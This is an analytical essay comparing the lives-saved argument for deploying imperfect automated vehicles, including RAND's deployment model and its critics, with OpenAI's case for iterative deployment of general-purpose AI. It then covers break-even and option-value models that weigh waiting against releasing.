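# What the debate over deploying imperfect automated vehicles implies for releasing imperfect general-purpose AI

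## The two arguments for releasing an imperfect system

An automated vehicle can drive itself without a human driver under set conditions, such as on the mapped streets of one city. This is Level 4 on the driving automation scale published by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Waymo's robotaxis are the best-known example. A Tesla on Autopilot doesn't qualify, because a human driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails.

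General-purpose AI is a model that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is built around a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text and can also draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question. The most capable are called frontier models. California law also uses that term, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar category, "general-purpose models with systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both.

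Automated vehicles and general-purpose AI models still fail, sometimes badly, and people disagree about whether to release them anyway. Advocates of automated vehicles say that a car somewhat safer than a human driver belongs on the road now, because more people would die while we waited for a near-perfect one. AI developers make a related argument for iterative deployment, but it rests on different premises. Iterative deployment means releasing successive imperfect models, often to few users first, and using what developers learn to make the next release safer.

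### The net-benefit argument for cars

Crashes on US roads killed more than 278,000 people from 2018 to 2024, or nearly 40,000 a year, according to Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Any delay in introducing vehicles that are safer than human drivers therefore leads to avoidable deaths. Frazier and Thierer call these an "invisible graveyard", since nobody can identify the people who would have lived.

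The net-benefit argument is that an imperfect system should be deployed if it prevents more harm than it causes, compared with waiting. For cars, the argument has five premises.

1. People who drive the same roads under the same conditions cause harm at a known rate, the human baseline.
2. The automated vehicle causes harm at a lower rate, if only slightly lower.
3. The worst that one failure can do is known and limited. This is bounded harm.
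4. The vehicle improves through use, because engineers learn from what happens on the road and correct the software.
5. If the vehicle turns out worse than they thought, the company or a regulator can stop it, withdraw it and repair what it did. This is reversibility.

Suppose that human drivers cause *h* deaths per hundred million miles and the automated vehicle causes *s*. Moving *m* hundred million miles from human drivers to the vehicle prevents *m* × (*h* − *s*) deaths. These miles are the exposure, the amount of use over which one counts the harms. As long as *s* is below *h*, the switch prevents deaths from the first day, and it would continue to do so even if the engineers never learned anything more. Improving the vehicle increases the number of deaths prevented, and in the model that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, built on this idea, that number grows over decades.

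Bounded harm and reversibility limit the damage if someone has misjudged *s*. A car that is worse than its maker believed does its damage one crash at a time, and the maker or a regulator can ground the fleet once the pattern shows. Grounding the fleet doesn't bring anyone back, so even for cars "reversible" mostly means "stoppable". The harm is also less bounded than it seems when considering a single car, because a thousand cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same morning, which a thousand human drivers rarely do. This is a shared failure, meaning one fault that shows itself in many copies of a system at once. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at the US road-safety regulator, describes a case that was mild compared with a shared brake fault. Twenty robotaxis from the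 company Cruise lost their connection to its operations centre together and boxed in another driver, causing a huge traffic jam.

### Iterative deployment in the same form

In early 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly. It now expected the first AGI to be one in a series of increasingly useful systems.

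1. Progress is continuous, so what developers learn from the current model helps them make the next one safe.
2. Real use reveals risks that tests and theory miss.
3. Society needs time to adapt, and a series of gradually better models gives it that time.
4. People get the benefits of AI sooner.

OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Developers test a model, release it, watch what people do with it and what it does for them, turn the surprises into new tests and safeguards, and repeat the cycle with the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such cycle. Limited use inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring.

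OpenAI hedged the 2025 statement more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that some models would pose unacceptable risks even given their benefits, and said it might then keep a model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had helped make.

### What the AI argument leaves out

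No premise in OpenAI's list compares the model with a person, so the list includes neither *h* nor *s*. They would be hard to supply because a general-purpose model has no single task. It may do better than a junior programmer and worse than a nurse, and for some of its uses, such as providing companionship at 3 a.m., there may be no human doing the same thing under the same conditions. "Somewhat safer than a human" has a fairly plain meaning for a taxi, but applying it to a chatbot requires specifying which human and which task.

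Of the items in OpenAI's list, the benefits that arrive sooner are the closest to the lives a safer car saves, but OpenAI offered no measurement comparing them with the harms of the same release. Its argument for *safety* is mostly that learning from this model's release will make the next one less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. If the learning stopped, a car with *s* below *h* would still be worth having on the road, but iterative deployment would lose most of its safety rationale.

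The potential harm from general-purpose AI is also not bounded. OpenAI described failures ranging from those that affect one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". In the same statement, it named autonomous vehicles as one of the fields from which it borrows the practice of layering safeguards so that several must fail before anyone gets hurt, but it did not borrow the net-benefit argument.

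Reversibility depends on how a developer releases the model. A developer can switch off a hosted model, which runs on its own computers, but can't recall open weights, which are model files that anyone can download. A hosted model's weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that developers can responsibly be much bolder with closed releases than with open ones because they have better options if something goes wrong. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to find out when to stop.

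### GPT-2 and the argument over its lesson

OpenAI had already tried something like this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write about a page of coherent text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew others could reproduce the work and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

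In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected partners. It by then called this method staged release, and planned to pause after each stage to study the effects. In August it released a version half the size of the full model. OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up that its partners were studying, among other things, how terrorists might misuse GPT-2 and whether statistical methods could detect its output. It released the full model in November.

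Outside scholars understood the purpose of GPT-2's staged release much as OpenAI had described it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) presents the staged release as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons for iterative deployment in 2025. Yet in that 2025 statement, the company contrasted its handling of GPT-2 with iterative deployment. It attributed the caution of 2019 to the old belief in a sudden AGI moment, under which one treats present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

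Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to part of the statement within days, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage praised most of the statement but said that the GPT-2 release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of this depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

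The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage, though he was an author of the February announcement and the first name on the May update. The announcement lists the dangers as fake news, impersonation and spam, and does not mention AGI. However, MIT Technology Review described staged release as a revision that OpenAI made in May, so the increments were not quite the plan from the start. OpenAI also said in February that it saw GPT-2 as a possible early sign of larger concerns, which makes the episode partly a rehearsal, although one can rehearse for a danger that grows steadily.

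Brundage was less concerned with the history than with what it might be used to excuse. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can delay a release. He called that "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI. His worry is reasonable because the car argument puts the burden on whoever wants to deploy, who has to show that *s* is below *h*. Without a baseline to beat, the burden can easily shift to whoever wants to wait.

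Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, has since given a contrary warning. In a passage that Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Clark wrote that it is hard to guess how severe a future risk will be, and that this becomes a big problem when people use imagined risks to justify present policy. GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but nobody knew that in February 2019, and finding it out in stages took nine months.

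### How different the next model may be

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often and change little between releases. OpenAI's next system might differ a great deal from its last one, and Trager was not convinced by the suggestion that the difference would be small.

Developers can apply what they learn from watching one model to the next only to the extent that the two are alike. A safeguard that works while a person has to guide every step of an attack may be useless once the model needs no guidance. Trager's objection doesn't require a sudden jump. The gap between two releases is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the time between them, so even smooth progress can leave a wide gap. Even if OpenAI is right that progress is continuous, successive models could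 differ too much for the lessons of one to apply to the next.

Events in 2026 have made the objection stronger. In September OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. A developer can learn only so much about that ability from years of watching people use weaker models. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI discussed safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation. The reason it gave, "the emergent complexity at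 each new level of AI capability", is close to Trager's point.

OpenAI's reply is that when a developer can't make the step in capability small, it can make the step in *access* small, by starting with a few trusted users, then adding more, and monitoring throughout. Nolan noted that the 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment. The phrase is missing, but the passage on constrained environments and trusted users describes the idea. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also forbids deploying a model of "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the Critical level it requires the safeguards to be in place during development. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted developers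 to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Downes (2026), commenting on the piece, took it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If safeguards have to be adequate before release, then pre-release tests must find many of the problems that learning from use was supposed to reveal. But OpenAI's own case for iteration began from the claim that such tests miss things.

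One could instead slow AI development, which narrows the gap itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support work on the tools for a deliberate, international slowdown, because competition keeps any one company from slowing alone.

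### What others have made of the comparison

Several writers, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have compared cars with AI, but they give quite different advice.

Frazier and Thierer argue that the experience with automated vehicles shows why policy should be based on measured results rather than speculative fears. They consider it a mistake that two bills to make it easier to deploy automated vehicles failed in Congress in 2017. They want Congress to keep states from regulating how companies develop AI models, which they think would repeat that mistake.

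Cummings concluded in 2023 that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, such as when self-driving cars brake hard for no visible reason. Cummings therefore argued that regulators should set operating limits and issue permits instead of deferring to industry. But Cummings opposed a ban on automated vehicles and called it irresponsible to demand even a pause on AI.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. Getting from 90% reliability to 99%, he said, takes as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. He expected AI to spread through society gradually, as self-driving has, doing some things well and failing at others.

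Frazier and Thierer's rule is attractive where results can be measured. Cars have a crash rate per mile, but they don't say what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose model. Their historical argument is also weaker than it sounds. They concede that the bills would not have prevented every death since 2017, but how many they would have prevented depends on how safe the vehicles of 2018 were, and the good record of today's vehicles doesn't show that. Karpathy's account also suggests that Congress was only part of the reason for the delay, since as late as 2025 he thought deployments were minimal, largely because the cars were not yet economical to run.

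Cummings's count of at least 25 deaths linked to automotive AI includes deaths involving driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, so it is not a record of automated vehicles in the sense used here. Karpathy thought AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, would take about a decade to work properly, but Astra reached the Critical level eleven months later. Adoption may still be slow, but slow growth in what the models can do looks doubtful.

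Cummings and Karpathy disagree about whether a language model or a self-driving car could do more harm in the worst case. Cummings said in 2023 that a language model might give you nonsense, while a self-driving car could kill you. Karpathy thought the danger from the car was more contained, and that in software it is "almost unbounded how terrible something could be". Events since then support Karpathy, at least for models that write and attack software. They also rule out the simplest argument from cars to AI, which is that if we tolerate imperfection in a two-tonne machine, we can surely tolerate it in a chatbot.

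### The premises that need evidence

Some of what the two arguments assume is a matter of fact, and evidence can bear on it:

- Automated vehicles cause less harm than people driving the same roads under the same conditions.
- For at least some uses of general-purpose AI, there is a human baseline that one can measure, and the model does better.
- The harm from one failure stays bounded, even when many copies share the fault.
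- Developers learn things from real use that tests before release would have missed, and those lessons still hold for the next, more capable model.
- A developer can stop a released system in time, and can repair a worthwhile part of the damage.
- The gains from releasing now, in lives or in other benefits, are larger than what a period of waiting would have bought.

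## A model of the lives lost by waiting

In November 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, estimated how many people would die on US roads if automated vehicles had to be nearly perfect before anyone could buy one. In some of the futures they examined, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that this work popularised the idea that a car 10% better than human drivers should be deployed. They both object to that idea.

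### How the model works

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model that estimates road deaths year by year in two futures, one with automated vehicles and one without. The difference is the number of lives saved or lost. The user supplies the inputs:

- how fast the number of miles driven would grow without automated vehicles
- how much safer ordinary cars and their drivers become over the same years
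- when automated vehicles go on sale, how quickly they spread and how far
- whether people travel more because of them
- how safe the vehicles are at launch, and how safe they become later
- upgradeability, meaning whether vehicles that people already own can receive the improvements

The model is roughly the *m* × (*h* − *s*) of the basic net-benefit argument, with all three quantities changing every year. *m* grows as automated vehicles take over more of the driving, *h* falls if ordinary cars get better brakes, and *s* falls as engineers improve the software. Upgradeability matters because people keep cars for a long time. If owners can't update their cars, one from the launch year stays as dangerous as the day it was sold, even as new cars improve.

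Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict any of these inputs. Anyone can enter their own values in RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), whose makers call the forces involved "deeply uncertain".

The main study, Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared three policies across 500 futures. Improve10, Improve75 and Improve90 allow automated vehicles to go on sale once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Improve10 saved more lives than the other two over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). At best, waiting saved about as many lives as Improve10.

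The 500 futures are combinations of assumptions that Kalra and Groves chose, so winning in all of them doesn't establish how likely a win is in reality. The result depends on the assumptions that all 500 share.

### Launching in 2020 or in 2040

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail. In one, Americans can buy automated vehicles in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. Most people are sceptical, and the vehicles take 40 years to account for 80% of all miles driven. They improve much faster than they spread, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than today's drivers. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.

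In the other future, regulators require the vehicles to be nearly perfect, and sales start in 2040. Buyers are more eager, so the vehicles account for 80% of miles driven after 30 years instead of 40. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, a little over half as many as in the first future.

A cruder version of the calculation shows where the gap comes from. Suppose that without automated vehicles 37,000 people would die in crashes every year, roughly the US figure for 2016. Suppose also that the vehicles' share of miles and their safety each rise by a constant amount every year, and that every vehicle gets every upgrade. The lives saved each year are then 37,000 × the vehicles' share of miles × the fraction by which they are safer.

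| Launch | Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | Year the vehicles become 90% safer | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer | 2035 | 777,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer | 2040 | 760,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer | never (they stay at 10%) | 89,000 |
| 2020 | 10% worse | 2035 | 771,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 2040 | 400,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, at least partly because travel grows in RAND's scenarios, so there are more deaths to prevent. But the early launch again saves about 1.9 times as many lives as the late one.

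Very little of that advantage comes from the years when the vehicles are imperfect. The early fleet saves only about 53,000 people from 2020 to 2035 because few people own the vehicles yet. About 70% of its advantage over the late fleet builds up after 2040, when both are equally safe. By then the early fleet already drives 40% of all miles, while the late fleet is just starting. The early launch saves more lives mainly because adoption is slow and it started 20 years sooner.

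For early deployment to save more lives than waiting, the vehicles must also improve after release. A fleet that stayed 10% safer forever would save 89,000 lives, far fewer than the nearly perfect fleet that arrived 20 years later. It makes little difference whether the improvement takes 15 years or 20.

### If the vehicles turn out worse than expected

Suppose that automated vehicles drive 5% of all miles and are 10% safer than human drivers. On those miles, human drivers would have caused about 1,850 of the 37,000 annual deaths, so the vehicles save about 185 lives a year. If their makers were wrong and the vehicles are 10% more dangerous, about 185 more people die each year. Either change is small, about 0.5% of annual deaths.

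A regulator could also see an excess of 185 deaths in the records within a year. The number of deaths typically varies by chance by about 43, the square root of the expected number, and 185 is more than four times that.

A smaller fleet takes longer to reveal the same fault, but it also kills fewer people each month. If a fleet causes 10% more deaths per mile than human drivers, the excess stands out from chance (at two standard deviations) once the fleet has driven far enough that human drivers would have caused 400 deaths. That is about 30 billion miles at the US rate that Koopman and Widen give, one death per 74 million miles. By then 40 extra people would have died, whether the fleet took three months or ten years to drive those miles.

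This works only if the regulator knows the human baseline to within a few percent, and that is hard. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A fleet that keeps to safer streets could look much better than the average driver while being worse than the people who drive on those streets. Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so they would give an earlier warning, but nobody yet knows how well they predict deaths.

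The calculation also treats crashes as independent. A shared failure, such as a faulty software update, could push the worst year's figure well above 185. It would still be hard for 5% of traffic to cause as much harm as the other 95%.

### Learning from use

RAND expects early deployment to speed up improvement because the software learns from miles driven on different roads and in different weather. In 2017, developers had only small test fleets with a trained driver behind each wheel. Waiting would lead to few additional deaths only if the vehicles improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves judged implausible in *The Enemy of Good*.

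This assumption determines the length of the wait. If engineers could use simulators and test tracks to make vehicles 90% safer within three years, regulators could require that standard and delay deployment by only three years. The 20-year delay in RAND's second scenario depends on the assumption that vehicles would be slow to become nearly perfect without customers using them.

Deployment since 2017 has followed neither of RAND's scenarios. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026. The company keeps its own fleet and adds one city after another, so it can learn from real traffic without first selling cars to millions of people. A limited service like this falls between selling to everyone and waiting for near-perfection.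 It provides much of the learning while exposing fewer people to a bad car, but it gives up some of the head start in adoption that accounts for most of the saved lives in RAND's first scenario.

### Knowing when a vehicle is 10% safer

Improve10 requires somebody to establish that a vehicle is 10% safer before it goes on sale. Kalra and Paddock had already shown in *Driving to Safety* that test driving can't do this. They calculated that vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries, which would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), vehicles would have to drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to give 99% confidence that they are any safer than a human driver. When RAND published the model,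 Kalra acknowledged that it didn't address how to establish a vehicle's safety, and said that people would really be onto something once they could answer that question too.

A large safety margin is much easier to confirm than a small one. Over 740 million miles, human drivers would cause about ten deaths. A vehicle that is 90% safer would cause about one, but a vehicle that is 10% safer would cause about nine, which is hard to distinguish from ten. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a discussion among four academics, Koopman gave a similar reason for wanting automated vehicles to be 10 to 100 times safer than people. A tenfold margin also leaves some room in case real roads are harder than the tests.

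I think that this is a more serious problem for Improve10 than it first appears.

The user of RAND's model enters the vehicle's true safety, but a regulator has only an estimate. Before launch, an estimate that the vehicle is 10% safer may be compatible with its actually being 10% less safe.

By the crude calculation in the table, a fleet that starts out 10% worse than human drivers and then improves still saves 771,000 lives, only about 6,000 fewer than a fleet that starts out 10% better. If only the total by 2070 matters, it makes sense to launch cars that are known to be more dangerous than people, provided that they improve. Koopman and Widen note that someone who takes the long view could argue for this. In the 2021 discussion Widen called it deployment on hope, and said it looked "a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs".

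Kalra and Groves didn't propose this, since even their most permissive policy requires a safer car from the first day. That requirement comes from a view about what we owe people on the road now, and the long-run total gives it almost no support. If nobody can verify the 10% improvement before launch, Improve10 may in practice come close to deploying cars in the hope that they are safer.

### Backlash, and a family tie

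Kalra's main caveat, she told RAND, was that a major public backlash against a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe vehicle, "could grind the industry to a halt", which might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right threshold for deployment probably lay somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. The report also ends by suggesting that a middle ground may save the most lives.

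RAND's two totals give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose an early launch might provoke a backlash that permanently ends automated driving before it has saved many people, while a late launch carries no such risk. The early launch still saves more lives on average if the chance of that backlash is below about 47%. A temporary halt would do less damage. The caveat therefore justifies some caution about the first vehicles, but public support would have to be very fragile to justify a 20-year wait. Surveys are needed to find out how much the public tolerates.

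RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report. The study was peer reviewed and funded by gifts from RAND's supporters and by RAND's own income. Anyone can change the inputs and run the model again, so the tie matters less for the arithmetic than for the judgements behind it. Readers have reason to want a second opinion on those, such as which futures to include and whether fast improvement without deployment is "implausible".

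### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen argue that automated vehicles must cause less harm overall than human drivers, but that this isn't enough, because a net count doesn't show who gets hurt or how. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote another researcher, Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, a net saving of 900 lives. Launching vehicles early to learn from their use can similarly shift risk from future road users to present ones.

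A net count can even include lives saved by automatic emergency braking as if the software's driving had saved them. Suppose every automated vehicle has this braking and most older cars don't. The automated fleet might have 10% fewer deaths than the average car only because of the braking, even though the computer driver is worse than a person would be in the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

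They also complain that good statistics may become an excuse for negligence. The law judges a driver on the particular crash, and "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the same standard applied to a computer driver that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, with the manufacturer held responsible.

The net-benefit argument can take most of this into account without requiring automated vehicles to be nearly perfect before release. A regulator can require that deaths fall among pedestrians and cyclists as well as in total, and can compare automated vehicles with new cars that have the same brakes. A court can hold a manufacturer liable for one crash while its fleet stays on the road. Delay also shifts risk onto the people whom human drivers kill in the meantime. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* treats this as perhaps the strongest argument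 against letting ethical research slow deployment.

The extra conditions can reduce the number of lives saved. A rule that no group may become worse off would keep Goodall's vehicle off the road and forgo saving 900 lives, and Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding such transfers may limit the safety benefit. Whether avoiding them justifies that loss is a moral question that counting deaths cannot settle. But their objection shows that knowing a vehicle is "10% safer" is not enough to decide whether to deploy it.

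RAND compares policies for a whole country, and its comparison gives no reason to trust a company's own estimate that its car has passed the threshold. *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (Koopman, 2022) describes the head of a company whose investors will withdraw unless it shows a car with no driver by the end of the month. The chance that nobody gets hurt is about five in six, and a billion dollars of the executive's personal wealth depends on the demonstration. Going ahead is clearly the best bet financially, because somebody else would suffer the injury.

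### Other ways to save the same lives

In *Selling AI*, Diane Bailey and Ingrid Erickson (2019) object to the lives-saved argument. They argue that promoters present automated vehicles as the only solution to road deaths, which draws attention away from solutions that already work. US road deaths peaked in 1972, and seat belts, airbags, better road design and campaigns against drunk driving brought them down. Bailey and Erickson don't dispute that automated vehicles could be safe.

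Their preferred alternative is the Safe System approach, which means designing roads so that inevitable human errors kill fewer people, for example with roundabouts, barriers and lower speeds. After Minnesota adopted it, road deaths fell by 40% over ten years. In Maryland, fatal crashes fell by 100% at the intersections that became roundabouts. Fatal crashes at any one intersection are rare, so the Maryland figure is less impressive than it sounds, and other changes during those ten years may have contributed to Minnesota's decline. But the measures are available now, and they also work in poorer countries where automated vehicles couldn't handle the roads.

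But a country can both build roundabouts and allow robotaxis. Kalra and Groves also included the improving safety of ordinary cars as an input. If other measures halved road deaths, automated vehicles would save about half as many lives, but launching them early would still save more than launching them late. RAND itself, with the National Safety Council, published a 2018 plan to end US road deaths by 2050 that relied mainly on the Safe System approach.

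That reply doesn't fully answer Bailey and Erickson, because they worry about attention and money, and the model doesn't include a budget. It can show that launching in 2020 is better than launching in 2040, but not that a dollar or an hour of a legislator's time does more good spent on automated vehicles than elsewhere. Koopman thought in 2021 that driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking would probably save far more people in the short term, since manufacturers could put it in every new car immediately.

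### Filling in the inputs for general-purpose AI

Some of RAND's inputs are easy to supply for a general-purpose model. The developer of a hosted model knows when it launched, can count conversations in place of miles, and can see how quickly use spreads. Upgrades are simpler than for cars because the developer can replace the model for everyone at once, unless it has published the weights.

AI's faster adoption weakens the case against waiting. Most of the lives in RAND's gap come from the decades it takes people to replace their cars, whereas people can start using a new chatbot without replacing anything. If automated vehicles had reached 80% of miles on launch day, a 20-year wait would have lost only the lives they would have saved in those 20 years. Businesses may still take years to reorganise around AI, so waiting would lose some of the head start, but delaying a model's release by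 six months would probably lose not much more than six months of its benefits.

The human baseline is harder to define for general-purpose AI. RAND's model has an input for extra travel, but this is a correction to the main calculation because most automated miles replace miles a person would have driven. With general-purpose AI, extra use may be a large part of the total. When an AI system does something no person would have done, such as keeping someone company at 3 a.m., it prevents no human mistakes, so *h* is zero and any harm it does is additional. The benefit may still be large, but it has to be counted as something other than harm prevented. The harms, from bad medical advice to fraud, also have no common unit like a road death.

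When automated cars improve, they fail less often at the same task. A new AI model may make fewer mistakes on old tasks but also be able to do dangerous things that its predecessor couldn't, so its *s* can rise even as it improves by every ordinary measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a formal model that accounts for part of this. It compares the future hazard that a pause for safety research would remove with the hazard people face during the pause, and it allows safety knowledge to lose value as capabilities advance. Doing the research first is best if research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over fully. Postponing it is better only if stronger AI models make the research more productive and early lessons would have faded. AI has no equivalent of the road-death register that could show which of these conditions hold. *Open Problems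 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists uncertainty about downstream impacts among the difficulties in deciding whether to deploy frontier AI.

A model for general-purpose AI also needs to include the risk that a tiny share of use causes enormous harm, which has no counterpart in RAND's model. With 5% of miles automated, vehicles 10% more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 185 more deaths a year, and vehicles 10% safer would prevent about 185. The harm from general-purpose AI isn't tied to the share of use in this way. One user in a hundred million, with help from an AI that can attack software or design a pathogen, might do more harm than all the other users' benefits could offset, and some of that harm might be irreversible.

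## Models in which waiting can be the better choice

RAND's model favours an early launch partly because it treats every mistake as correctable. Economists and philosophers have modelled technologies that might do irreparable damage, and in some of those models waiting is better. How long to wait depends largely on how people find out that the technology is dangerous.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that a new AI system would bring a benefit of *B* a year but might also cause an irreversible loss of *L*. Waiting *T* years before releasing it would lower the probability of that loss by *p*. Releasing it now beats waiting only if

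*B* × *T* > *p* × *L*

The left side is what people give up by waiting, and the right side is the expected loss they avoid. Because *p* is the amount by which waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe, a 20% chance of catastrophe is no reason to wait if five more years of research would leave it at 20%.

Two illustrative cases show how much the result depends on *B*. In both, the wait is five years and the loss is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive.

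- If the system would save 100,000 lives a year, waiting costs 500,000 lives. The break-even *p* is about 1 in 16,000.
- If it would save 60 million lives a year, roughly all deaths worldwide, waiting costs 300 million. The break-even *p* is 3.75%.

Someone who thinks five years of safety research would cut the risk by one percentage point should therefore wait in the first case and release in the second. Nobody has measured *p*, and nobody has measured *B* for a system that doesn't exist yet.

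The same rule explains why *p* matters little in the argument for cars. A probability can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so waiting is never the better choice when *L* is smaller than *B* × *T*. The fleet in the earlier example saves about 185 lives a year. If a shared failure could kill 2,000 people before anyone took the fleet off the road, a five-year wait would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of that failure by more than 46 percentage points.

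The rule leaves out the dangers of waiting. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to make it safe, but also exposes them for longer to other threats, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might have removed. One has to subtract any such added risk from *p*. However, the figure of 8 billion counts only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future generations will use a much larger *L* and accept a longer wait for a smaller *p*.

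### The value of keeping an option open

People often wait in order to learn something, and they can then change their minds. The break-even rule doesn't account for this, because it treats waiting as a fixed delay with a fixed effect. The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, and by the start of the second period everyone knows what the land is worth.

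Suppose developed land is worth 10 in each of two periods, so developing at once brings in 20. Undeveloped land is worth nothing in the first period and either 0 or 36 in the second, with equal chances. Its average value is 18, so someone who compares only the averages develops it. A person who waits can develop the land in the second period if it turns out to be worth 0, for a gain of 10, and keep it as it is if it turns out to be worth 36. Waiting is therefore worth 23 on average, which is more than developing at once. The option value is 5, the difference between 23 and 18.

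Option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can do at least as well as someone who has to choose before. This holds even for people who don't mind risk. But option value doesn't always justify waiting. If development were worth 15 a period, building at once would bring in 30, while waiting would bring in only 25.5.

In the OECD's account, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A pause on AI therefore has no option value if nobody studies the systems during it, or if nothing they study bears on the danger. The OECD also notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. Delay can have irreversible costs, such as the deaths of patients whom AI might have helped save. Extinction differs from these losses because it would leave nobody to make a better choice later.

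### Learning by waiting and learning by use

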